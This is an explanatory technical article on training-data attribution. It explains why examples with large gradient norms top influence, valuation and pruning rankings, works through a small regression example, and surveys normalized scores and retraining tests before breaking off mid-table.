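# High-gradient-norm outliers: what they reveal about training data and model behaviour

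## What gradient-norm outliers are and which methods select them

A gradient-norm outlier is a training example whose loss gradient with respect to the model's parameters is much larger than that of most other examples in the same dataset. These examples are usually odd in some way, such as a photograph with the wrong label, a surname with an unusual spelling, or a web page that repeats one phrase many times. Methods that score training examples for different purposes often rank them near the top. It is not yet clear whether the model depends on these examples or whether they rank high because of how the scores are calculated.

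### Loss, gradient and gradient norm

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. The per-example gradient gives the direction and rate of steepest increase in the loss on one training example, so training on that example alone would move the parameters in the opposite direction. The gradient norm is the length of this gradient, and it measures how strongly the example would change the parameters.

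Suppose a small classifier tells lobsters from crabs using two measurements from each photograph, with one parameter per measurement. For a photograph with measurements 1 and 2, the model gives "lobster" a probability of 0.95. If the label is "lobster", the loss (minus the natural logarithm of the label's probability) is about 0.05. In this type of model the gradient is the error in the probability times the measurements, so its norm is 0.05 × √(1² + 2²), or about 0.11. If somebody had labelled the same photograph "crab" by mistake, the same model would have a loss of about 3.0. The gradient would point in the opposite direction, and its norm would be about 2.12, nineteen times as large.

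A gradient can therefore be long because either the error or the input is large. If the measurements were 10 and 20 and the probabilities stayed the same, every gradient would be ten times as long, even though the model's errors would be the same.

An example is an outlier if its gradient norm is far above that of most of the dataset when measured. The timing matters because a network that trains long enough to fit the mistaken "crab" label will have a small loss on it, and usually a small gradient. The network's design also matters. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) reports an experiment with randomly flipped labels on 1% and 5% of the images in four standard datasets. After training, the flipped images' gradient norms stood out more sharply in networks with batch normalization, a layer that rescales the network's internal signals, than in networks without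 it.

### Four uses of example scores

Training data attribution means estimating how much each training example contributed to a given model output. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022), a survey of the field, describes most of this work as ablation, which measures how much the model changes when an example is missing. Measuring this exactly requires retraining the model without the example, which takes too much compute to do for every example in a large dataset. An influence function estimates the change from gradients and the curvature of the loss, without retraining. It needs the training example's label, because the loss and its gradient can't be computed without one.

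Data valuation scores each training example by its contribution to the model's overall performance. The usual method, described by Choe, Ahn and colleagues (2024) in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?*, is to add the example to various subsets of the data and take a weighted sum of the changes in performance. Leave-one-out valuation uses a single subset, the rest of the dataset. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, uses subsets of every size, and it and its relatives generally do better than leave-one-out in practice, according to *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026). These methods also use the labels. They require repeated retraining, so large-scale valuation uses influence functions instead. Choe and colleagues treat valuation and attribution as the same thing.

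Dataset pruning shrinks a training set while trying to keep the accuracy of the full one. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (2021) introduced a pruning score called GraNd, which is the expected gradient norm of an example at a given point in training. The method uses labels to compute the scores and keeps the examples with large ones. The justification is a bound showing that an example with a small expected norm can have only a limited effect, at that point in training, on how the model learns the rest of the data, though a large norm does not guarantee a large effect. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that pruning looks for a set of examples that is sufficient for the task, while attribution mostly looks for examples that are necessary. Given two near-copies of a useful photograph, a good pruning method may drop one, whereas most attribution methods would score both about the same.

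Active learning chooses which unlabelled examples a person should label next. It is the only one of the four that works without the label of the example it scores. A method can still estimate which candidate would change the model most once labelled, but it has to use the model's own guesses about the label. A blurred or ambiguous image can therefore raise a candidate's score, but a mistyped label can't, because nobody has labelled the candidate yet.

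Language models don't quite fit this scheme. In pretraining, the long first phase of learning from raw text, nobody supplies labels, and the next piece of text serves as the correct answer. The data therefore has no wrong labels in the usual sense, but it does contain a lot of broken text.

### Which examples come out on top

**Wrong labels.** Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, show a picture of a crab that a standard dataset labels "lobster". Mislabelled examples like this score especially high on self-influence, an example's estimated influence on the model's loss on that same example. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced the attribution method TracIn, explains why. A mislabelled image is an outlier, so its influence is strong. That influence lowers the image's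 own loss because little else in the dataset trains the model to give that image its wrong label.

**Rare but correct cases.** Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, trained a small network to predict the language of origin of 20,000 surnames from 18 languages. They then used influence functions to find the training names that influenced its correct answer, "Russian", for the surname Vasyukov. The list included Mihailutsa, Bakai and Jugai, which are labelled "Russian" in the dataset but which the model misclassified as Japanese. When they divided each influence score by a measure of the example's overall effect on the model, the list changed to Gasyukov, Tzarakov and other names ending in "kov".

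**Ambiguous or unlearnable cases.** *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (2021) includes a handwritten 4 that is labelled 8 and would look like a 9 if a small stroke closed the top. It ranked fifth among the helpful training examples for another mislabelled 4, but only when the scores were used without normalization, which divides them by a measure of gradient size. The example is both mislabelled and ambiguous, so the categories overlap. Replacing a digit with a colour photograph of a truck while keeping the digit's label creates an example with nothing to learn.

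**Malformed or very long text.** *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the training batches (groups of examples that a model processes in one step) where the gradient norm suddenly jumped contained many documents in which one short string repeats at length. The training data for the OLMo 2 language models now excludes any document with 32 or more repeats of a span of 1 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words). The link between repeated strings and spikes was inconsistent, since the same string could coincide with a spike in a large model but not in a small one, or in one ordering of the data but not after a reshuffle. The gradient norm was also measured over a whole batch, so it is weaker evidence about any single document.

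Length alone can have a similar effect, even in good text. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) sum the gradients of all the tokens in a passage. They note that web passages tend to have larger gradients than single encyclopedia sentences because they are longer.

A high score does not show which of these kinds an example is. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) stress in *Dissecting Sample Hardness* that even a method that reliably finds hard examples cannot identify which type a dataset contains. They separate hard examples into mislabelled ones, outliers from a different source than the rest of the data, and atypical ones that are rare but valid. They planted eight varieties in image and tabular datasets and tested how well 13 scoring methods could find them, in more than 14,000 set-ups. Random wrong labels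 and unrelated images were fairly easy to find. Atypical examples were harder, as were mistakes that human labellers tend to make, such as calling a car a truck. GraNd did well when there were few hard examples but fell behind simpler methods as the share of hard examples grew.

### Removal effect, data property or artifact

If the mislabelled crab photograph tops a list, it may have a large removal effect, meaning that the model would behave differently if retrained without it. The score may instead reflect a real property of the data, the wrong label, even though removing the photograph would barely change the model's behaviour. In that case, the score correctly flags a bad label but is wrong as an estimate of the removal effect. A high score can also be an artifact, which means that it comes from how the score is built or when it is measured and has no matching removal effect. For example,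 an ordinary news article may rank high only because it is long and the method sums over tokens.

The test for the removal effect is to train models with and without the example and compare their loss on the behaviour of interest. A single pair of runs is not enough, because two runs on identical data also differ. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, measuring one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ requires at least on the order of 1/σ² models, so halving the uncertainty takes about four times as many runs. The result also depends on which behaviour one measures, since leaving out the Mihailutsa example might change only how the model handles Mihailutsa.

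Researchers have to inspect an example, or check it against a second set of labels, to establish a data property. They can expose an artifact by keeping the data fixed and changing the score, whether by normalizing it, computing it at another stage of training, or splitting long documents into pieces of equal length. If the example then ranks lower, and retraining without it also had no effect, the high rank was an artifact. The lower rank alone is weak evidence, because normalization would also demote an example that has a large gradient norm and whose removal has a large effect, hiding its real influence.

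Retraining without an example may show no effect even when the example matters. If two near-identical photographs share the same wrong label, removing either one may change nothing, while removing both changes the model. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven et al., 2026) lists these missed group effects and sensitivity to randomness in training among the reasons researchers increasingly doubt leave-one-out as a target. Leave-one-out retraining is still the most direct test available for a single example.

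Someone cleaning a dataset mainly needs to know about the examples themselves. If high scores help find wrong labels, a list of high-scoring examples is useful whether or not those labels did any harm. The TracIn paper assumes that a person would review the list by hand. This review matters because a mislabelled crab should be relabelled or removed, while a lobster half hidden by clutter is a valid example. Seedat and colleagues suggest that collecting more examples like the lobster may be the right response. Li and colleagues warn that cleaning procedures which treat both kinds as outliers discard the rare cases most important for training a model.

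Knowing a property of the training data is not enough to explain a particular output. A list of Russian names that the model misclassifies as Japanese is a poor explanation of why it classified Vasyukov as Russian. Barshan and colleagues argue that such a list undermines trust, especially because one odd example can top the list for many inputs, though they accept that a developer looking for bugs may want it. Normalization limits the effect of outliers but does not guarantee that the selected examples are relevant. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences that carry a given fact or grammatical pattern. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but they did not always contain that fact or pattern.

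Choe and colleagues want data valuation to support credit and compensation for the people who write training text. They found that plain influence functions frequently returned outliers with high gradient norms as the "most valuable" data, and they switched to a normalized version. If payment depends on these scores, an artifact in them costs somebody money. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes doubts about what influence scores reflect.

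Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026), in *FU-AUTHOR*, show how much such payments can change. They trained a small language model on 20 popular out-of-copyright books, treated 15 as works whose authors earn a share and the other five as free, and split each dollar according to TRAK, a gradient-based attribution method. The authors' share started at 72 cents, close to their share of the books. Keating and colleagues then trained the model further on those 15 books while making it unlearn the five free ones, and the authors' share fell to 26 cents. Yet another language model, acting as judge, matched the output to the right book 82% of the time, up from 67%. They suggest that extra training shortens the gradients of the authors' text and unlearning lengthens those of the free text, so credit shifts to the text the model has learned less well. The model's accuracy at predicting unseen passages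 from the authors' books also fell, from 68% to 48%, so it is debatable whether it was still getting full value from them. But further training on the authors' books helped to cut their pay by almost two thirds, which is hard to explain if the score tracks contribution.

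## The mathematics behind the shared ranking

In the experiment with the twenty books, further training seems to have cut the authors' pay by shortening the gradients of their text. Many other scores would also fall, because they contain the gradient norm as a factor. This is one reason methods built for different purposes rank the same examples highest. Linear regression is the easiest place to check whether the factor belongs in these scores, because one can work out by hand the exact effect of removing an example.

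### A line through five points

Four of the points (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (1,4) and (10,10) lie on the line y = x. The exception is (1,4), where somebody typed a 4 instead of a 1. The least-squares line through the origin has the slope that minimises the sum of squared errors. That slope is the sum of x × y divided by the sum of x², which is 118/115, or about 1.026.

The effect of removing a point depends on its residual and its leverage. The residual is the label minus the prediction, which is 4 − 1.026 = 2.974 for the mistyped point. Leverage measures how much a point's input position lets it pull the fit towards itself. For a line through the origin, it is the point's x² divided by the sum of x² over all the points, so (10,10) has a leverage of 100/115 and (1,4) has only 1/115. Multiplying the label of (1,4) by ten would raise the slope to 1.34, while doing the same to (10,10) would raise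 it to 8.85. A single outlier can shift a least-squares fit by any amount, as Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey.

When a point is left out, the slope changes by exactly

−(residual × x) / (sum of x² × (1 − leverage)).

If the loss is half the squared residual, the numerator is the point's gradient, and its size is the gradient norm.

| Point | Residual | Leverage | Gradient norm | Change in slope on removal |
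|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | −0.026 | 0.009 | 0.03 | +0.0002 |
| (2,2) | −0.052 | 0.035 | 0.10 | +0.0009 |
| (3,3) | −0.078 | 0.078 | 0.23 | +0.002 |
| (1,4) | 2.974 | 0.009 | 2.97 | −0.026 |
| (10,10) | −0.261 | 0.870 | 2.61 | +0.174 |

The mistyped point, (1,4), has the largest gradient norm, but removing (10,10) moves the slope almost seven times as far. The change in slope is proportional to the point's gradient divided by 1 − leverage, and this divisor is 0.99 for (1,4) but only 0.13 for (10,10). A high-leverage point's residual is small partly because the point pulls the line toward itself. Fitted without (10,10), the line would predict 12 at x = 10 and miss by 2 instead of 0.26.

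Cook's distance, which the statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced in 1977, combines the two quantities in one number:

(residual² × leverage) / (p × s² × (1 − leverage)²).

Here p is the number of parameters and s² is the estimated noise variance, which is 2.23 in this fit. Cook's distance is 0.035 for (1,4) and 1.56 for (10,10).

The residual is still useful. Several early outlier-detection methods picked the point with the largest residual, which would correctly find the typing error here. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd's survey, this is the right choice if the error shifts the mean of a normally distributed point, but Cook and Sanford Weisberg proved that under other assumptions the most likely outlier may have a smaller residual.

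The large effect of removing (10,10) also depends on the typing error, because (10,10) limits how far the wrong label pulls the line. Without (1,4), all the remaining points lie on y = x, and removing (10,10) as well would change nothing.

### The influence function

Neural networks have no exact shortcut like the one for regression. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted an approximation from robust statistics. The derivation has four steps.

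1. Give every training example a weight of 1 and add up the weighted losses. At the trained parameters this total is at its minimum, so the weighted gradients sum to zero.
2. Raise one example's weight slightly. The minimum moves to wherever the gradients balance again. Differentiating the balance condition gives H × (movement per unit of weight) + g = 0, where g is the example's gradient. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss, which measures how steeply that loss curves upwards in each direction.
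3. Solve for the movement, which is −H⁻¹g per unit of added weight. Removing the example takes its weight from 1 to 0, so if the rate stayed constant all the way, the parameters would move by H⁻¹g.
4. Multiply by t, the gradient of the loss on a test example, to estimate how much the test loss would rise:

influence = t · H⁻¹g.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding them up. A positive score means that the training example helps, because removing it would raise the test loss. (Koh and Liang use the average loss instead of the sum, which adds a factor of 1/n without changing the ranking.)

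The derivation assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that training reached it. Neither assumption holds for most neural networks. Even for the five points, where both hold, the influence function ranks them the wrong way round. H is the sum of x², or 115, so the estimated change in slope is 2.97/115 = 0.026 for (1,4) and 2.61/115 = 0.023 for (10,10). The estimate for (1,4) is almost exactly right, but the one for (10,10) is less than a seventh of the true value. The influence function uses the curvature with the example still in the dataset, and (10,10) contributes 100 of the 115 units. Removing it leaves only 15, so the slope changes much more than estimated.

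A Newton step corrects this by recomputing the curvature without the removed example. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) point out in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* that the step is exact for least squares. However, it needs a new matrix inverse for every removal. They also analysed logistic regression, the type of model in the lobster and crab example, on idealized data with many more examples than parameters. Their bounds imply that when one example is removed, the influence function's average error is roughly √d times the Newton step's, where d is the number of parameters.

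For models of this kind, another correction takes less computation. In *Rescaled Influence Functions*, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) divide each example's influence by 1 − leverage. For logistic regression, they generalize leverage to p(1 − p) × (x · H⁻¹x), where p is the predicted probability. When they removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples from five image, text and audio datasets, the plain influence function typically underestimated the effects, and the rescaled one came close to the results of refitting. The two functions agree when there are far more examples than parameters, because no single example then contributes much of the curvature. Large neural networks usually have far more parameters than examples, but the influence functions commonly used for them omit the correction.

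Curvature can also enlarge an outlier's score. Dawid, Huembeli and colleagues (2021) explain in *Hessian-based toolbox for reliable and interpretable machine learning in physics* that the gradients of typical examples tend to lie in directions where the loss curves steeply, since many examples constrain the parameters there. An outlier's gradient may lie in a nearly flat direction, and multiplying by H⁻¹ divides by the curvature. If the curvature is 100 in one direction and 1 in another, gradients of equal length in those directions produce parameter changes that differ by a factor of 100. In networks, some curvatures are close to zero or negative, so practitioners add a constant called damping to the curvatures before inverting. Damping of 10 would reduce the factor of 100 to 10.

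The five-point example also shows the shared ranking in its simplest form. The model has one parameter, so t is a single number for any test point. For a test point at (5,5), t is about 0.65, and the influence function multiplies every training gradient by 0.65/115. A different test point changes the multiplier, but it is still the same for all five training points. Its sign reverses if the test point lies above the line instead of below it. The training points therefore have the same order by size of influence, with (1,4) first, for every test point that is not exactly on the line.

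### TracIn and self-influence

TracIn estimates something else, namely how much each training example reduced the test loss during training. Its derivation in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* starts from a single training step. If the step uses one example and has size η, the parameters change by −ηg. For a small step, the loss on the test example therefore falls by about η(t · g). Adding this up over all the steps that used the example gives

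TracIn = sum over steps of η(t · g).

If a step uses a batch of b examples, each example's term is divided by b. Without the small-step approximation, the scores of all the training examples would add up to the total fall in the test loss. The approximation was good in a small digit classifier, where the predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. Replaying every step is impractical, so most users compute t · g only at a few saved checkpoints.

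TracIn does not use a Hessian or estimate the effect of removing an example. It gives credit to both of two near-identical photographs, even though leave-one-out retraining can miss their influence. The TracIn paper presents this as an advantage over influence functions. A high TracIn score can therefore correctly measure an example's contribution during training even when retraining without that example has no effect.

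For self-influence, the test example and the training example are the same, so t equals g. The formulas become

- influence function: g · H⁻¹g
- TracIn: sum over steps of η‖g‖²

where ‖g‖ is the gradient norm. TracIn self-influence is therefore nothing more than a weighted sum of squared gradient norms, which is why it ranks examples so similarly to the gradient norm itself.

In the regression, the influence function gives self-influences of 0.077 for (1,4) and 0.059 for (10,10). Leaving each point out actually increases its own loss by 0.078 and 1.97, respectively. The score for the mistyped point, (1,4), is almost exact, but it ranks first only because the score for (10,10) is more than thirty times too small.

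### Norm times cosine

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them:

t · g = ‖t‖ × ‖g‖ × cos(t, g).

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For a given test example ‖t‖ is constant, so the ranking depends only on the gradient norm of each training example and its cosine with the test gradient. Influence functions have the same structure, with H⁻¹g in place of g. In *Outlier Gradient Analysis*, Chhabra, Li and colleagues (2024) start from the observation that the training example's own gradient is the only part of the influence formula that differs between training examples. They therefore search for harmful examples by looking for outliers among the gradients directly.

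A large gradient norm can outweigh a lower cosine only when the model has at least two parameters. Suppose two ordinary training examples have gradients (1,0) and (0,1), and an outlier has gradient (3,4), with norm 5. Their dot products are 1, 0 and 3 with a test example whose gradient is (1,0), and 0, 1 and 4 with one whose gradient is (0,1). The outlier ranks first both times, although in each case an ordinary example's gradient points in exactly the same direction as the test gradient. Ranking by cosine would put that ordinary example first, with a score of 1 compared with the outlier's 0.6 or 0.8.

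More generally, an example whose gradient is R times as long as a rival's outranks it whenever its cosine is more than 1/R of the rival's. An example with a gradient fifty times as long can therefore rank higher even if it matches the test gradient very poorly. But the norm only limits how large the influence can be. The outlier above has no influence on a test example with gradient (4,−3), because the two gradients are at right angles.

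Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Dependency beyond Similarity*, cite earlier findings that the same few training examples, which have large gradient norms, rank as most influential for almost every output. They fine-tuned four music-generating models on 30,000 ten-second segments and compared six attribution methods and three variants. They standardized the scores for each output, then averaged each segment's score over all outputs. This average, the part of the score that does not depend on which piece the model generated, was substantial in every case.

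One of the six methods ranks by cosine similarity alone, so gradient norm cannot be the whole explanation. If the gradients of most outputs share some direction, a training segment whose gradient aligns with that direction will score well for nearly all of them, however small its norm.

### GraNd and EL2N

The pruning score GraNd needs no test example. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* justifies this by considering a single training step. The step lowers the loss on some other example, with gradient t, by roughly η times the sum of t · g over all the training examples, where η is the step size and g is each training example's gradient. Leaving out one training example changes that total by η(t · g). The cosine of the angle between t and g cannot exceed 1, so the change is at most η × ‖t‖ × ‖g‖. Since η and ‖t‖ are the same whichever training example is left out, ranking the examples by this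 bound means ranking them by ‖g‖. GraNd averages this norm over networks that start from different random parameters.

The argument gives a worst case, where the test example's gradient lines up perfectly with the training example's. It also covers only one step. Long gradients may cancel each other out, as the paper acknowledges, and at the minimum of the five-point regression all five gradients sum to zero. The gradient of (1,4) is −2.97, and the other four add up to +2.97.

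Computing a gradient for every example is expensive, so the paper derives a cheaper score, EL2N. A classifier with K classes produces K raw outputs, called logits, and converts them into probabilities. The gradient is a sum over classes:

g = sum over classes of (predicted probability − correct value) × (gradient of the logit).

The correct value is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. Now assume that the logit gradients are at right angles to each other and have about the same length for all classes and examples. Then ‖g‖ is proportional to the length of the list of prediction errors, and

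EL2N = average of ‖predicted probabilities − correct values‖.

For the mislabelled lobster photograph, the model gives "lobster" 0.95 and "crab" 0.05. The errors are 0.95 and −0.95, so the photograph's score is 1.34. With the correct label it would be 0.07. An example reaches the maximum score, √2 (about 1.414), when the model is certain of one wrong class. *BERT on a Data Diet* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2022) computed EL2N for news stories with the language model BERT. The highest-scoring stories, at about 1.413, included a report of a rapper joining a college football practice, labelled "Business", and a report of a journalist's kidnapping, labelled "Sports".

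EL2N measures only the error and ignores everything else that affects the gradient's length. The paper reports that this approximation becomes accurate after a few epochs (passes through the data), and that EL2N works even better for pruning than GraNd. In the regression, however, its counterpart would be the size of the residual, 2.97 for (1,4) and 0.26 for (10,10), which is even further from the true effects of removing those points than the gradient norm is.

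### Shapley values and the sign of a score

The Shapley value of a training example is the change in performance when it joins the dataset, averaged over every possible order of adding the examples one at a time. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 50% with no data and 90% with either of two identical photographs, and that having both adds nothing. A third photograph has the wrong label and lowers accuracy by 5 points whenever it joins, so its Shapley value is −5 points. Each copy joins before the other in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 20 points, whereas leave-one-out would give both 0 because removing one copy still leaves the other.

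A harmful example therefore belongs at the bottom of a valuation list. The influence function also puts it there if t is the sum of the gradients of many correctly labelled validation examples. A mislabelled photograph of a lobster pulls the model towards calling lobsters crabs, while correctly labelled lobsters pull it the other way. The cosine is therefore negative, and a large gradient norm makes the score strongly negative. Self-influence compares the gradient with itself, so the cosine is 1 and the same unusual example goes to the top, with a large positive score instead of a negative one.

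In the regression, influence scores for a test point at (5,5) run from −0.017 for the typing error, (1,4), to +0.015 for (10,10). The typing error therefore ranks last by signed influence. It ranks first by self-influence and by absolute influence, which Barshan and colleagues use when they describe the problem. The last-place ranking depends on the test labels being right, since (1,4) would look helpful for a test point with the same typing error.

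Curvature can make the sign of an influence score unreliable. In a small artificial dataset with 150 points, 10 of them mislabelled, Chhabra and colleagues found that a logistic regression gave the mislabelled points large negative influence scores and the others positive or near-zero ones. In a neural network on a harder artificial dataset, the scores of the two groups overlapped, although the gradients of the mislabelled points were still distinct. So a large or unusual gradient can still be good evidence of a wrong label when the influence score computed from it is not.

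### Dividing by the gradient

If long gradients cause the same examples to appear everywhere, dividing by gradient length is the natural remedy. Barshan and colleagues derive two normalized scores, both called RelatIF, by limiting how much the model as a whole may change.

θ-RelatIF limits the change in the parameters. It identifies the training example that could change the test loss most if the parameters moved by no more than a small distance δ. Changing an example's weight by ε moves the parameters by ε‖H⁻¹g‖, so the largest permitted change in weight is δ/‖H⁻¹g‖. Multiplying this by the influence gives

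θ-RelatIF = (t · H⁻¹g) / ‖H⁻¹g‖.

Since ‖t‖ is constant for a given test example, this ranks training examples by the cosine between the test gradient and the parameter change.

ℓ-RelatIF limits the expected squared change in the loss, averaged over the labels that the model itself considers likely. A similar calculation gives

ℓ-RelatIF = (t · H⁻¹g) / √(g · H⁻¹g).

The quantity under the root is the example's self-influence. This score is also a cosine, but with distances adjusted for curvature. In practice the two versions selected similar examples. Across 10,000 test digits, θ-RelatIF raised the number of different training examples ranked first from 2,704 to 8,582.

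A simpler option divides each gradient by its own length before doing anything else. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, call the result renormalized influence:

renormalized influence function = (t · H⁻¹g) / ‖g‖.

This removes the length of the gradient but keeps the extra weight that H⁻¹ gives to flat directions. *FrED* (2026), which concerns models that generate data by removing noise, uses versions of both approaches as baselines, and their formulas differ only in whether the denominator includes the curvature. The choice is unimportant under heavy damping because H⁻¹ then shrinks every direction by nearly the same factor. RelatIF and plain gradient cosine therefore produce similar rankings, as *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) shows.

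For TracIn, Hammoudeh and Lowd divide both gradients by their norms at every checkpoint and add up the cosines, weighted by step size. They call this gradient aggregated similarity (GAS). *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes how cosines also keep long answers from dominating the selection of training data for language models.

A single gradient norm for the whole network can hide large differences between layers. In a test with image classifiers, the first and last layers held 0.04% of the parameters but contributed more than half of the gradient norm of the test images studied. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore also offer a version that normalizes each layer separately.

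Hammoudeh and Lowd normalize for a different reason than Barshan and colleagues. They were looking for training examples that an attacker had planted, and they found that the usual scores missed them because of what they call the low-loss penalty. By the chain rule, a gradient is the sensitivity of the loss to the model's output times the sensitivity of the output to the parameters. They prove that, for a model with one output and a standard loss such as squared error, a lower loss always means a smaller first factor, though there are exceptions with several classes. An example that the model predicts confidently and correctly therefore gets a score near zero, unless the second factor is very large.

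They demonstrated the problem with an easy test, training networks to tell frogs from airplanes using 10,000 colour photographs and 150 handwritten zeros labelled "airplane". Networks trained on the photographs alone classified new zeros almost at random, but those also trained on the zeros always called new zeros airplanes, so the training zeros plainly caused that behaviour. Yet no standard method consistently ranked zeros among the five most influential examples for a new zero, and influence functions favoured frogs. The training zeros were so similar that the networks learned them very well, often with a median loss several orders of magnitude below that of the photographs. After normalization, the top five were consistently zeros.

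The factor in the formula that gives too little credit to examples the model has learned well also gives too much to outliers, which is why misclassified names displaced relevant ones in the surname example.

### What normalization discards

Gradient size does affect training. In a step of plain gradient descent, a gradient ten times as long moves the parameters ten times as far. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that large gradients have large effects, but they object to the approximations in the standard scores, which can depend almost entirely on the loss.

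The five-point regression has one parameter, so every cosine is 1 or −1. Both forms of RelatIF and renormalized influence therefore give all five points scores of equal size, although removing (10,10) moves the slope about 760 times as far as removing (1,1). Gradients can point in far more directions in a model with millions of parameters, but normalized scores still omit the same information about size.

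Koh and Liang trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten ones from sevens. When they left out the factor in the influence formula that depends on the training example's loss, many training images that the model already classified easily appeared to have a lot of influence, though it should have been close to zero. Dividing by the gradient norm carries a similar danger, although it also removes the effect of the input's size.

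Some evidence also suggests that the shared part of a score reflects a real effect on the model. Han and colleagues subtracted the average score instead of dividing by a norm, which separates a segment's general influence from its influence on one piece of music and keeps both. They then removed the 3,000 segments with the highest scores at a given level and fine-tuned the models again. Their results indicate that each level, including the general one, affects the model's behaviour within its scope. If so, the segments that repeatedly rank highest do so partly because the model as a whole depends on them.

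Hammoudeh and Lowd tested their normalized scores on ordinary images without planted examples. They removed the highest-ranked training examples, retrained, and counted how often the new models misclassified the chosen test image. At every removal size, the normalized rankings led to at least as many misclassifications on average as the original ones. If gradient norms at the scored checkpoints predicted the effects of removal well, discarding them should have made the rankings worse.

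These results are compatible because the scores measure different things. RelatIF selects the example with the largest effect on one prediction relative to its effect on the whole model. This is sensible for explaining a prediction, and it deliberately demotes examples that change the whole model a lot. Predicting what would happen without an example also requires the size of its effect, but the regression shows that the gradient norm of the fitted model can be the wrong measure of that size. In the regression, the norm needed a correction for leverage, and dividing by the norm does not make that correction.

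### When to measure

A gradient norm describes one moment in training. When a network first trains on the mislabelled lobster photograph, it may give the label "crab" a probability of 0.05, an error of 0.95. If it later memorizes the label and gives it a probability of 0.99, the error falls to 0.01. Everything else being equal, the gradient norm is then 95 times smaller, and the squared norm, which TracIn self-influence sums, is about 9,000 times smaller. A score computed at the end of training will therefore be very small, even though the network has changed its parameters to fit the photograph and may depend on it heavily.

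For the same reason, the low-loss penalty depends partly on which stages of training a method covers. Influence functions use only the final parameters, and the network had learned the 150 zeros thoroughly by the end of training. TracIn also covers earlier stages, when the zeros had a larger loss than the photographs. It found the zeros more often than influence functions did, but still not reliably.

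Even within the third epoch of that experiment, the median loss on the zeros varied by seven orders of magnitude. The original form of TracIn scores an example only at the steps that use it, so near-identical zeros could receive very different scores depending on when in the epoch their batch came up. Scoring every example at the same checkpoints avoids this.

The ranking also varies between checkpoints. In a test with planted label errors, the TracIn paper found more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top at the 30th checkpoint, and more mislabelled trucks at the 150th, probably because the network learned the classes at different times. Late checkpoints contribute little because the loss has flattened and the gradients are small. In a digit classifier, one checkpoint from the middle of training matched the full TracIn scores better than the last one did.

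Measuring gradient norms early in training doesn't guarantee that their order will match the removal effects either. If the slope in the five-point regression starts at 0 and rises, (10,10) begins with a gradient norm of 100 and the typing error, (1,4), with 4. The typing error has the largest norm only once the slope reaches about 0.97. The early order matches the removal effects here only by luck. If (1,4) were not in the dataset, (10,10) would still start with a gradient norm of 100, but removing it would not change the final slope.

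Before training, the gradient norm depends heavily on the network's random starting parameters. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* originally reported good results for GraNd scores at this stage, but those results came from a software bug, and the corrected version finds that the scores perform poorly. After a few epochs, the scores become useful for image classifiers, provided they are averaged over several networks.

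The right time to score examples also depends on the model and the data. When Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, they found that choosing training examples by very early scores could be worse than choosing them at random. For news topics, the scores became acceptable after about 500 steps. They took longer for sentence pairs, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, and the early top-ranked examples had a very uneven mix of labels. The researchers settled on a full epoch, which was 3,750 steps for the news stories and 12,272 for the sentence pairs.

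## Removing one example and retraining

A large gradient norm can put an example near the top of many rankings, but the direct way to test whether the model depends on that example is to delete it and retrain. Barshan and colleagues did this for a simple model and found that the outliers have large effects. The results are harder to interpret in deep networks, because two training runs differ even on the same data.

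### Large effects spread over the whole model

Barshan and colleagues first measured how often the same examples came up. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, all small colour photographs in ten classes. For each test image, they listed the five training images with the largest positive influence, once with influence functions and once with each of the two normalized RelatIF scores. Influence functions filled the 50,000 places in its lists with only 4,869 different images, while the RelatIF scores filled theirs with 26,381 and 26,550. The network gave the correct label an average probability of 0.51 on the images that influence functions selected and more than 0.9 on those that RelatIF selected. The images that kept recurring therefore tended to be ones that the network fitted badly.

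The retraining experiment used logistic regression on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. For each of 100 random test digits, Barshan and colleagues removed the training digit with the largest positive influence and retrained with all sources of randomness fixed. They repeated this with the training digit RelatIF ranked highest and with the test digit's nearest neighbour in the training set. The table gives means and standard errors. The last column is the square root of the sum of squared changes in loss over the training set.

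| How they chose the removed digit | Change in test loss | Change in parameters | Change in training losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | 0.0106 ± 0.0023 | 0.039 ± 0.003 | 0.879 ± 0.092 |
| θ-RelatIF | 0.0084 ± 0.0027 | 0.004 ± 0.001 | 0.080 ± 0.033 |
| ℓ-RelatIF | 0.0086 ± 0.0028 | 0.004 ± 0.002 | 0.068 ± 0.036 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.0048 ± 0.0025 | 0.003 ± 0.001 | 0.044 ± 0.024 |

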